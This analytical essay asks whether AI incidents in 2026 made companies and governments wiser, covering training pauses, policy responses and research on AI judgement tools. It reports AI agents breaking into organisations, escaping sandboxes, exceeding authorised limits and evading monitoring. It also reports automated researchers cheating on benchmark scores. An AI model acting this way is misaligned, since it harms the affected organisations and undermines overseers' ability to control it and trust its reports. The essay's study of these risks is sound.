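The argument that AI will force humanity to become wiser depends on people responding to danger with better judgement. The events of 2026 are a first test of this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems, and for the rest of the year companies and governments had to decide how to respond.

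Frightened people may make speeches and then carry on as before, so the test needs criteria that words alone cannot meet. Five changes would be evidence of better judgement:

- Companies disclose incidents faster.
- Companies accept a real cost, such as lost sales or a smaller lead over rivals, to make their systems safer.
- Governments adopt rules and penalise anyone who breaks them.
- Outsiders can check whether a company has done what it promised.
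- The changes last after public attention fades.

A company can meet the first two within weeks. Laws usually take much longer, and less than five months passed between the July intrusion and early December.

### The incidents and their disclosure

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The AI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and nearly 700 of them joined the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

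Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, so the public heard about some of this roughly three months late.

Disclosure then improved. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But it did this voluntarily, and a federal requirement to report incidents was still only a proposal in December.

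### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI company staff wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but a letter can only put pressure on a company. The pauses in training are better evidence that companies acted more wisely, because the companies lost time by pausing.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

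The company seems to have used those days well. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and tightened its network restrictions. But the pause was much shorter than the year-long one in Gan's model.

Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

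OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was probably a larger sacrifice than the pauses because it meant giving up a product launch. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want a system that exceeds its instructions.

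In February, before the incidents, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Yet by the end of August it had paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). This is one of the clearer signs that an incident changed a company's behaviour, because Anthropic did something it had recently stopped promising to do.

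### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September calling for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he published "Part Two", as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), and this time he included numbers.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry.

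The delay also took people off other work. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

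Observers disagree about how much restraint this shows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead. A commenter on the post pointed to the transfer of researchers as another real sacrifice.

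*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, is much less favorable. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its prospectus for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blogger takes this as a sign that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also that the announcement was partly publicity. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

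Häggström, who had criticised Bostrom's case for an early launch, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

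Some arithmetic supports him. He supposes that AI might go through six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay could be shorter because Anthropic can do other research during them. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which could matter a great deal if people used the time to study each model.

Anthropic says that no safety incident caused the six-week delay. If that is true, the delay shows foresight, which is part of wisdom, but it is weak evidence that people learn to be careful from accidents.

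The company also had strong reasons to keep building. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in history according to UA.News, and its new shareholders will expect it to grow.

### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor and give an independent committee of its board responsibility for the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* calls the external audits the most interesting part, because managers would no longer be the only people judging their own controls.

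But the accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, puts no government agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't tell the auditors what to test. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

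Officials followed up after the accord's ceremony by meeting the companies on 3 December and setting the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, but outsiders can at least see whether the companies meet them.

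Trump has refused to go further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said AI needed careful watching but opposed any international rules that would "control or stifle" it. His June order on AI security ruled out mandatory licences. It asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days, but they can decline.

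In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on AI. Nearly three months later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported several new bills but still no agreement on what a final law should contain. One bill, introduced on 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

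Voters may have changed more than Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of them may have been worried about electricity bills rather than losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

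The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Trump vetoed a safety bill and every member voted, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Some Republicans support new rules, and members of both parties have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents and report their causes to Congress.

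In November the US Commerce Department did issue a binding rule, which restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. At the time, Nvidia's chief executive was facing a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The rule may slow Chinese companies, but it does not make American AI systems safer.

The White House said in September that a new US–China dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Its aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions, though neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

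### How the responses score

| Response | Faster disclosure | Costly restraint | Binding rule | Outside check | Still in place in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Yes, more than 100 organisations told | Yes, but brief | No | Partial; fixes unverified | Pauses over; OpenAI says tighter security remains |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Known through press reports | Yes, size unknown | No | None reported | Unclear |
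| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Prospectus, then essay | Yes, size disputed | No | METR assesses the company, but outsiders cannot verify the dates | Yes |
| White House accord | No public duty reported | No slowdown required | No | Promised by 31 December | Yes, with first deadlines set |
| US–China dialogue | Warning channel is an aim | None | No | None | Talks continue |
| Bills in Congress | Some would require it | Some would require it | Not yet | Some would require it | Yes |

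The companies became more open and accepted some costs, partly because of the incidents and perhaps also because of pressure from voters and a wish to influence future laws. Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply. Until there is one, any company that slows down has to worry that its rivals won't do the same.

People who work on the issue disagree about whether a federal law will pass. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become engaged and several states were passing laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought Democrats might find it difficult to write a bill that satisfied both the White House and their own voters.

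### What happened after the Cuban missile crisis

The hotline and test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 are a useful comparison because people have had decades to see their effects. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

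The treaty meets the criteria that the responses of 2026 have not yet met. It was binding, it stopped tests that the military wanted, it has lasted for over 60 years, and other countries could check compliance because nuclear explosions in the open air spread detectable fallout. But in March 1963, five months after the crisis, neither the hotline nor the treaty existed, and someone applying the same criteria would have found little more than speeches and negotiations. The lack of binding AI rules in December 2026 is therefore disappointing but not conclusive.

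The treaty left out underground tests, though, because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and they carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The crisis also helped drive the arms race. Soviet leaders thought weakness had forced them to back down, so they built more missiles. The two sides' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 30,000 warheads in 1962 to more than 60,000 in 1986.

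An AI incident could have the same effect. A government that sees how much damage AI agents can do may decide to control them more carefully, or it may decide it needs better agents than its rivals. Trump expressed some of both views in Shenzhen, where he called for caution while celebrating American leadership.

Verifying an AI treaty would also be more like verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests than one on atmospheric tests, because a training run produces no fallout for outsiders to detect. Inspectors would need access to data centres or reliable information about chips. The dispute over Anthropic's November date shows that outsiders cannot verify even a delay that a company has publicly announced.

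### Could safety measures make the eventual disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that companies could make things worse by learning from each incident and fixing what went wrong. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a fall that would have broken an ankle may kill her. It would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

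1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect it to have at that point.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not grow more dangerous over time. It also does not seem to apply to measures that limit how powerful AI becomes. A ban would reduce the damage a later failure could do, and the paper mentions bans and hardware restrictions as policies that might follow from its argument.

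Suppose, for example, that people would survive an AI failure in any of the next three years, but a failure after that would kill everyone. Without safety measures, the chance of failure is 75% a year, so the chance that the first failure comes after year three is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. With safety measures, the yearly chance falls to 60%, but the chance that the first failure comes after year three rises to 0.4³, or 6.4%.

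The paper considers three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. For example, if the chance of failure were 20% this year and halved every year, the total chance of a failure would be only about 35%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. If the yearly chance of failure can't fall below some fixed level above zero, failure becomes certain in the long run.

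They add that doing harm takes less precision than preventing it, and that AI's ability to protect people might fall behind its ability to harm them, if only for a while. For example, agents in OpenAI's September tests helped the company by finding unknown flaws, but agents that can find such flaws can also use them to escape.

A second group, the mitigators, would reduce the damage from a failure, like someone putting a net under the climber. The paper argues that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and may also delay the failure. It makes an exception for measures like handles fixed to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. OpenAI's network restrictions and shutdown systems seem to be such measures, since they may both prevent an escape and limit the damage if one happens.

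The third group of arguments concerns what happens after the first failure. One argument is that a worse first failure would teach people more, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. The paper's reply is that the same reasoning would apply to every later climb, and that people may not act on the lessons quickly enough to keep up with AI.

In another version, a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If we save the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but we should obviously save the village anyway. Cappelen and colleagues accept this when the later attacks will happen regardless. They think AI is different because an early disaster might make a later one less likely.

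In the numerical example, an early failure protects people only if it stops the development of more powerful AI or teaches them enough to make that development safer. OpenAI's most advanced training stopped for 11 days after the September incident and then resumed. If companies resume after every failure, the date of the first failure matters much less than the chance of failure once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. In the example, that chance in year four is 75% without the safety measures and 60% with them.

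The authors could reply that these incidents were too small to count as failures, which they define as events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. A disaster on that scale might lead governments to stop AI development for good, but they call a similar hope "somewhat naive" in the paper. If early disasters don't lead people to stop, there is little reason to leave out safety measures so that one happens sooner.

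A weaker version of their argument, that AI will attract more money and develop faster if it appears safe, still deserves attention. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, has just raised a record sum, though nobody can say how much of it came because of that reputation. A safety measure that reduces risk by a tenth could do more harm than good if it also persuades investors to fund much more powerful systems.

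### What small failures can teach

Some forecasters count on smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting in time. For that to work, people must also learn from those disasters how to prevent the large one.

The incidents may not make companies and governments act more wisely, because people usually fix the fault they have just seen. After September, OpenAI restricted internet access and repaired the flaws its agents had found. These changes will help against another agent that escapes in a similar way, but they may do little about a system that behaves well during tests because it has learned what its testers look for. If companies remove only the failures they can see, the remaining failures will tend to be harder to detect.

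Surviving a near miss can also make people overconfident. Pieces of insulating foam struck space shuttles on many flights that landed safely, and NASA's managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a strike damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

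Sometimes people don't know how close they came to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis, American crews dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The story became widely known only decades later, so the officials who negotiated the test ban could not have learned from it. AI companies may also miss near-disasters if their agents can act without being monitored.

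A record of harmless incidents is also weak statistical evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose none of 100 independent incidents was catastrophic. If each had carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all of them (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even that calculation assumes that the next system will be like the previous ones, but companies are trying to build much more capable systems.

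A company that has practised shutting down its agents, warning other organisations and letting outsiders inspect its records will probably handle a larger emergency better, provided the emergency develops slowly enough for people to respond. That practice might not help if a superhuman system could disable the shutdown controls or hide what it was doing.

People can also study possible failures before they happen. Kitsch Liao, who researches China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war. He expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider, and wants governments to work through such scenarios first.

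## A programme for building AI that improves human judgement

Learning good judgement from accidents is risky when one of them could kill everyone. Liao wants governments to work through possible disasters beforehand, and several researchers want to build AI systems that would help them do it. These judgement tools would help people reason, forecast, deliberate or reach agreements. People might make better decisions about the most dangerous AI if they had good tools before it arrived.

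The idea took shape in 2024, when the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued in *Project ideas: Epistemics* that AI could soon have a large influence on what people believe, and that early work could lead it to improve their reasoning rather than manipulate them. That year, AI Impacts also offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. The organisers expected the quality of humanity's decisions to eventually depend on how well AI could think about unfamiliar situations.

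Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped run the competition, and Lizka Vaintrob then set out a full programme in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. They doubt that anyone could bring a useful tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable products soon after they become possible. But a tool might be brought forward by a few months, or even by years if nobody expects to profit from it. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can decide whether a protection arrives before the danger it guards against.

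Developers could speed up a tool's development by collecting training data, such as records of past decisions that went wrong. They could also write tests that show which versions work best, persuade AI companies to give the project computing power, or make the tool easy enough for busy officials to use. Much of this needs nobody's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires rivals to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools.

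### What developers would build

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity to a crew that lands on an unknown planet and opens the airlock without testing the air. It says of such a crew, "If you survive, it's because you were lucky, not because you were wise." The series describes about 20 tools that could be built with AI systems available now or soon. The table lists some of these tools, along with automated philosophy from the 2025 proposal, and suggests how to check each one.

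| Tool | What it would do | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing | Show where a claim came from and how good the evidence is | Read the original sources |
| Reliability tracking | Show how often a person or organisation has been right on a topic | Compare old statements with what happened |
| Automated briefings | Give officials the facts they need for a decision | Check the facts; missing ones are harder to find |
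| Forecasting on demand | Estimate how likely an event is | Wait for the outcome |
| Automated negotiation | Search for a deal that every side would accept | Ask each side; a better deal may still exist |
| Confidential verification | Check whether people are keeping an agreement without exposing their secrets | Stage violations and see whether the tool catches them |
| Automated philosophy | Help people reflect on moral questions, or try to answer them | Check the logic; nobody has an agreed list of right answers |

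Outsiders had no way to confirm the dates of Anthropic's training delay. Confidential verification could have helped, with an AI inspector reading the company's internal records and reporting only whether pretraining had begun. Forethought suggests similar inspectors for arms treaties, because countries might admit an inspector that could not pass on anything else it saw.

An inspector like this would need very strong security. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has a programme called *Scaling Trust* that will fund basic research on how AI agents can deal with each other securely and offer multi-million-pound prizes for the best tools.

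Better AI cannot remove one limit on negotiation. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep private what the goods are worth to them, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. Each side can gain by misstating that value, and sometimes both misstate it so much that they miss a deal. An AI mediator could still find many agreements that tired diplomats would overlook.

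### Five steps between a tool and a safer world

A judgement tool lowers extinction risk only if several steps succeed in turn. Suppose developers want to give officials a forecasting system that would warn them against approving a dangerous AI model. The probabilities below are unmeasured and only illustrate how the steps combine. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Chance of getting this far |
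|---|---|---|
| Developers build the tool in time | 80% | 80% |
| Its forecasts are reliable | 60% | 48% |
| Officials trust it | 50% | 24% |
| It changes their decision | 40% | 9.6% |
| The new decision lowers extinction risk | 50% | 4.8% |

The whole chain has only about a 4.8% chance of success, even though no single step looks hopeless. The project may still be worth a great deal. If success cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, the project would lower it by 0.048 percentage points on average, which is equivalent to saving about 3.8 million of the eight billion people alive.

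Developers can also build many tools. If 20 tools each had a 4.8% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be about 63%. But they would probably share some causes of failure. If there were only a 40% chance that officials were willing to change course at all, and they otherwise ignored every tool, the figure would drop to about 37%, even with each tool's overall chance still at 4.8%, and adding more tools could not raise it above 40%.

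The same chain can also lead to harm. Suppose officials can't tell good tools from bad ones and trust either kind half the time. The chance that an unreliable tool changes their decision is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6.4%, compared with 9.6% for a reliable one. A campaign that persuaded officials to trust AI advice in general would increase both figures. Tests of reliability are therefore at least as important as the tools themselves. The group's 2026 series includes public tests that would compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation.

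### How to build a wise machine

A tool that only retrieves facts would not help much with a decision that no one has faced before. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson and his colleagues list several reasons why such a decision can be impossible to calculate. The values at stake may have no common scale, as when someone must choose between family and career. Nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the choice may change what the person wants. Several of these difficulties apply to a decision about launching superhuman AI.

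Besides rules of thumb, people use stories about what might cause what, and these strategies often conflict. In one of the paper's examples, Daphne, a leading heart specialist, consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. The rules "trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more" are both usually sensible, and to choose between them she had to notice what she did not know.

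In this account, metacognition, or guiding one's own thinking, involves finding missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the chosen strategy has produced an absurd or dangerous answer. Current AI systems often invent an answer when they should say they don't know.

Researchers have suggested two ways to train metacognition. Developers could first teach a model to recognise when a situation calls for a particular strategy, such as humility, and then teach it to apply that strategy. Or they could train the model to explain its choice of strategy while carrying it out. With either approach, they would judge the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Developers might also add a separate module that looks for contradictions, or make the system stop and reconsider when its confidence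 falls below a set level.

To measure progress, researchers could adapt tests of wise reasoning in people. A test might describe a bitter family dispute, ask what should happen next and have trained raters score the answer on qualities such as whether it considers other viewpoints. The details would have to be new, since models may have been trained on the published versions. Other AI systems could score the answers if their scores agreed with those of the human raters.

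But a model could earn a high score for sounding wise by learning to mention every viewpoint and admit uncertainty, without letting either affect its decisions. Johnson and his colleagues accept that testing beforehand has limits and conclude that society should adopt such systems slowly, but competing companies may not wait.

Metacognition could serve a bad purpose. A skilled fraudster, for example, knows the limits of his knowledge and sees things from his victim's point of view. The paper draws on a 2020 model of wisdom, co-written by Vervaeke, that combines sound metacognition with a moral concern for truth and the common good. The proposals for machines deal mostly with metacognition.

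The authors reply that people with wise metacognition tend to cooperate more and care more about the common good, so wise machines might too. But this correlation is among humans, who also have feelings such as guilt and shame, and it may not hold for machines. Their other reply is stronger. They admit that building wise AI would be riskier than stopping AI altogether, but companies are already making AI more capable, and the authors think a capable system is safer if it knows its limits.

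### Automated researchers and tasks with scores

Alignment research offers a test of how much AI can help when researchers can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study of ten common faults in language models, including deception, helping with harmful requests, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and hiding uncertainty.

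For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

The researchers scored each method by the share of possible improvement it achieved. If a model rose from 60% to 80%, for example, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another would have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%. They also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's performance in mathematics,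 general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the methods nearly always helped.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the conditions differed. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of that many attempts can score well by luck alone. If all 150 methods were equally effective and each score had a random error of about three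 points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

The agents sometimes tried to exploit this, and the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

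In a separate trial, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 before it had received most of its normal alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next, but the trial measured only the ten faults the agents were trying to fix.

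The study directly supports part of Forethought's programme, since automated alignment research is one of the tools Forethought wants to speed up. It also has some bearing on wisdom, because a model that stops flattering users and indicates when its answers are uncertain has gained some of the intellectual humility that Johnson and his colleagues describe. But in two later runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

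When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. That is a bad sign for making AI wiser, because there are few good benchmarks for wisdom in AI. The agents could also fail 149 times without hurting anyone and then keep their best result, whereas a government deciding whether to allow a superhuman AI would have one attempt and might not survive a wrong decision.

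### Checking advice when nobody knows the answer

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why success on scored tasks may not carry over. They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is wrong in a consistent way.

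Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An AI trained to satisfy those physicists would have learned to defend the aether. Experiments eventually corrected the mistake, but people may not get a second chance if they release a misaligned superhuman AI that they believe is safe.

AI could make such mistakes harder to find. Training that rewards a model for convincing reviewers removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and they can produce more research than people have time to read. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

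Shared mistakes are a further problem. Suppose an AI writes ten papers that all find a new model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, they are all wrong with a probability of at least 5%. Someone who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident in the result. A government would make the same mistake if it treated ten AI advisers that all ran on one company's model as independent.

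Much of a philosophical problem can be impossible to test. A program could have found the misprint in Bostrom's table of launch dates by checking the number against the formula. But there is no answer key for whether to choose the date for the sake of humanity's survival or for the sake of the people now alive. An AI could explain the arguments for each, but people would still have to choose.

Proponents reply that some kinds of judgement can be checked against later events, so researchers can score a forecasting tool on thousands of questions before anyone uses it for an important decision. This helps with short-term questions about familiar subjects. It helps less with extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a forecast that proved too optimistic, and a tool that predicts elections well may make poor forecasts about superhuman AI.

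Researchers can also divide a hard question into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue for opposite answers until they reach one disputed point that a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that may share the same errors. They propose testing such methods on problems that experts can check but beginners cannot. If beginners who use debate reach the experts' answers, that would be some reason to trust debate on problems that nobody can check.

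This seems to be the best available reply, because it makes part of the doubt testable by experiment. But success would show only that people can supervise an AI that knows as much as an expert, and superhuman AI would know more than any expert.

### Will the tools come first?

The programme also depends on timing. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths. In the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces a superintelligence, and the world has to face it with today's institutions. In the second, AI speeds up the whole economy first, which might make societies richer and more experienced with AI but might also leave them in turmoil. In the third, "epistemics first", which is the programme's goal, AI improves how people find information and make decisions before it becomes extremely powerful.

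The first path would prevent most of the programme from working, because progress would be too fast for people to build the tools and learn to use them. Forethought replies that technology rarely advances in a single jump, that existing AI systems are nearly capable enough for many of the tools, and that people can adopt a new technology quickly once it works well. It also thinks people can influence the order.

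A rough calculation shows how much a short speed-up might achieve. Suppose the tool and the danger are equally likely to come first, and the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. Finishing the tool three months sooner raises its chance of coming first from 50% to about 60%. If people expect the danger a year before the tool, the same speed-up raises the chance from 16% to 23%. If they expect it three years before, the chance stays below 1%. Money for judgement tools therefore does the most good when people expect the tool and the danger at about the same time.

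The gain would be smaller if the tools also made dangerous AI arrive sooner. Better forecasting and research systems might make AI companies more productive, and popular systems would attract investment. If a project finished a tool three months early but also brought dangerous AI forward by two months, it would gain only one month.

Some dangers have already arrived before the tools were ready. In February 2026, the group still called its tools early sketches, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers also get faster feedback on making AI more capable than on making it safer. Chen and colleagues warn that the hardest alignment failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, so automated alignment research could fall behind even if it keeps improving. Training for good judgement would presumably fall further behind, because its results take longer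 to appear and are harder to score.

A late tool could still be useful, because superhuman AI would continue to pose a risk after it arrived, and people would keep making decisions about it for as long as they controlled it.

### Advice that leaders don't want

Good advice often fails to change decisions. In the first half of 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to attack the Soviet Union. In 2019, a US government exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of medical equipment, but officials had fixed little of this when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness propose AI tools that would let people explore scenarios like this whenever they wished. These tools would make such exercises cheaper, but they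 would not make officials fix the problems the exercises revealed.

AI might even make bad advice easier to get, because a leader who dislikes one system's answer can ask another. If five independent advisers each had a 20% chance of approving a dangerous plan, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one approved it. Commercial systems may also become more agreeable because customers prefer agreement, a problem that experiments on sycophancy have examined.

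Forethought treats getting people to use these tools as part of the work. Developers could first build a reputation for accuracy on ordinary questions and, before a crisis, prepare important institutions to use the tools. Rivals who don't trust each other's experts, such as the American and Chinese governments, might also both accept a risk estimate from a forecasting system with a long public record.

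Many of the proposed tools are also for people outside government. Voters, journalists and members of Congress could use them to see that a leader had ignored a warning, which would make ignoring it riskier for the leader. An institution could also choose its AI adviser in advance and publish the advice, so that nobody could quietly consult other AIs until one gave the answer they wanted. These measures would work best in countries where the public can remove a leader, and companies that build AI in secret could avoid most of them.

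### The same tools in the wrong hands

Tools that improve reasoning can also help people who want to mislead others. The 2026 designs include a program that highlights misleading sentences. A propagandist could keep rewriting a draft until the program highlighted nothing, much as the automated researchers improved their methods by checking a score. The final text might be more honest, or it might mislead readers in ways the program couldn't detect. AI can also make false arguments more persuasive, which separate experiments have tested.

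Coordination tools carry a larger danger. A system that lets people negotiate in complete secrecy would help companies fix prices and officers plan a coup. Forethought warns that small groups could use such tools to seize and keep power. It also worries that a government could use tools that make promises unbreakable to extort its rivals with credible threats. Even a well-meant agreement could do harm if it permanently committed humanity to a choice that people later saw was wrong.

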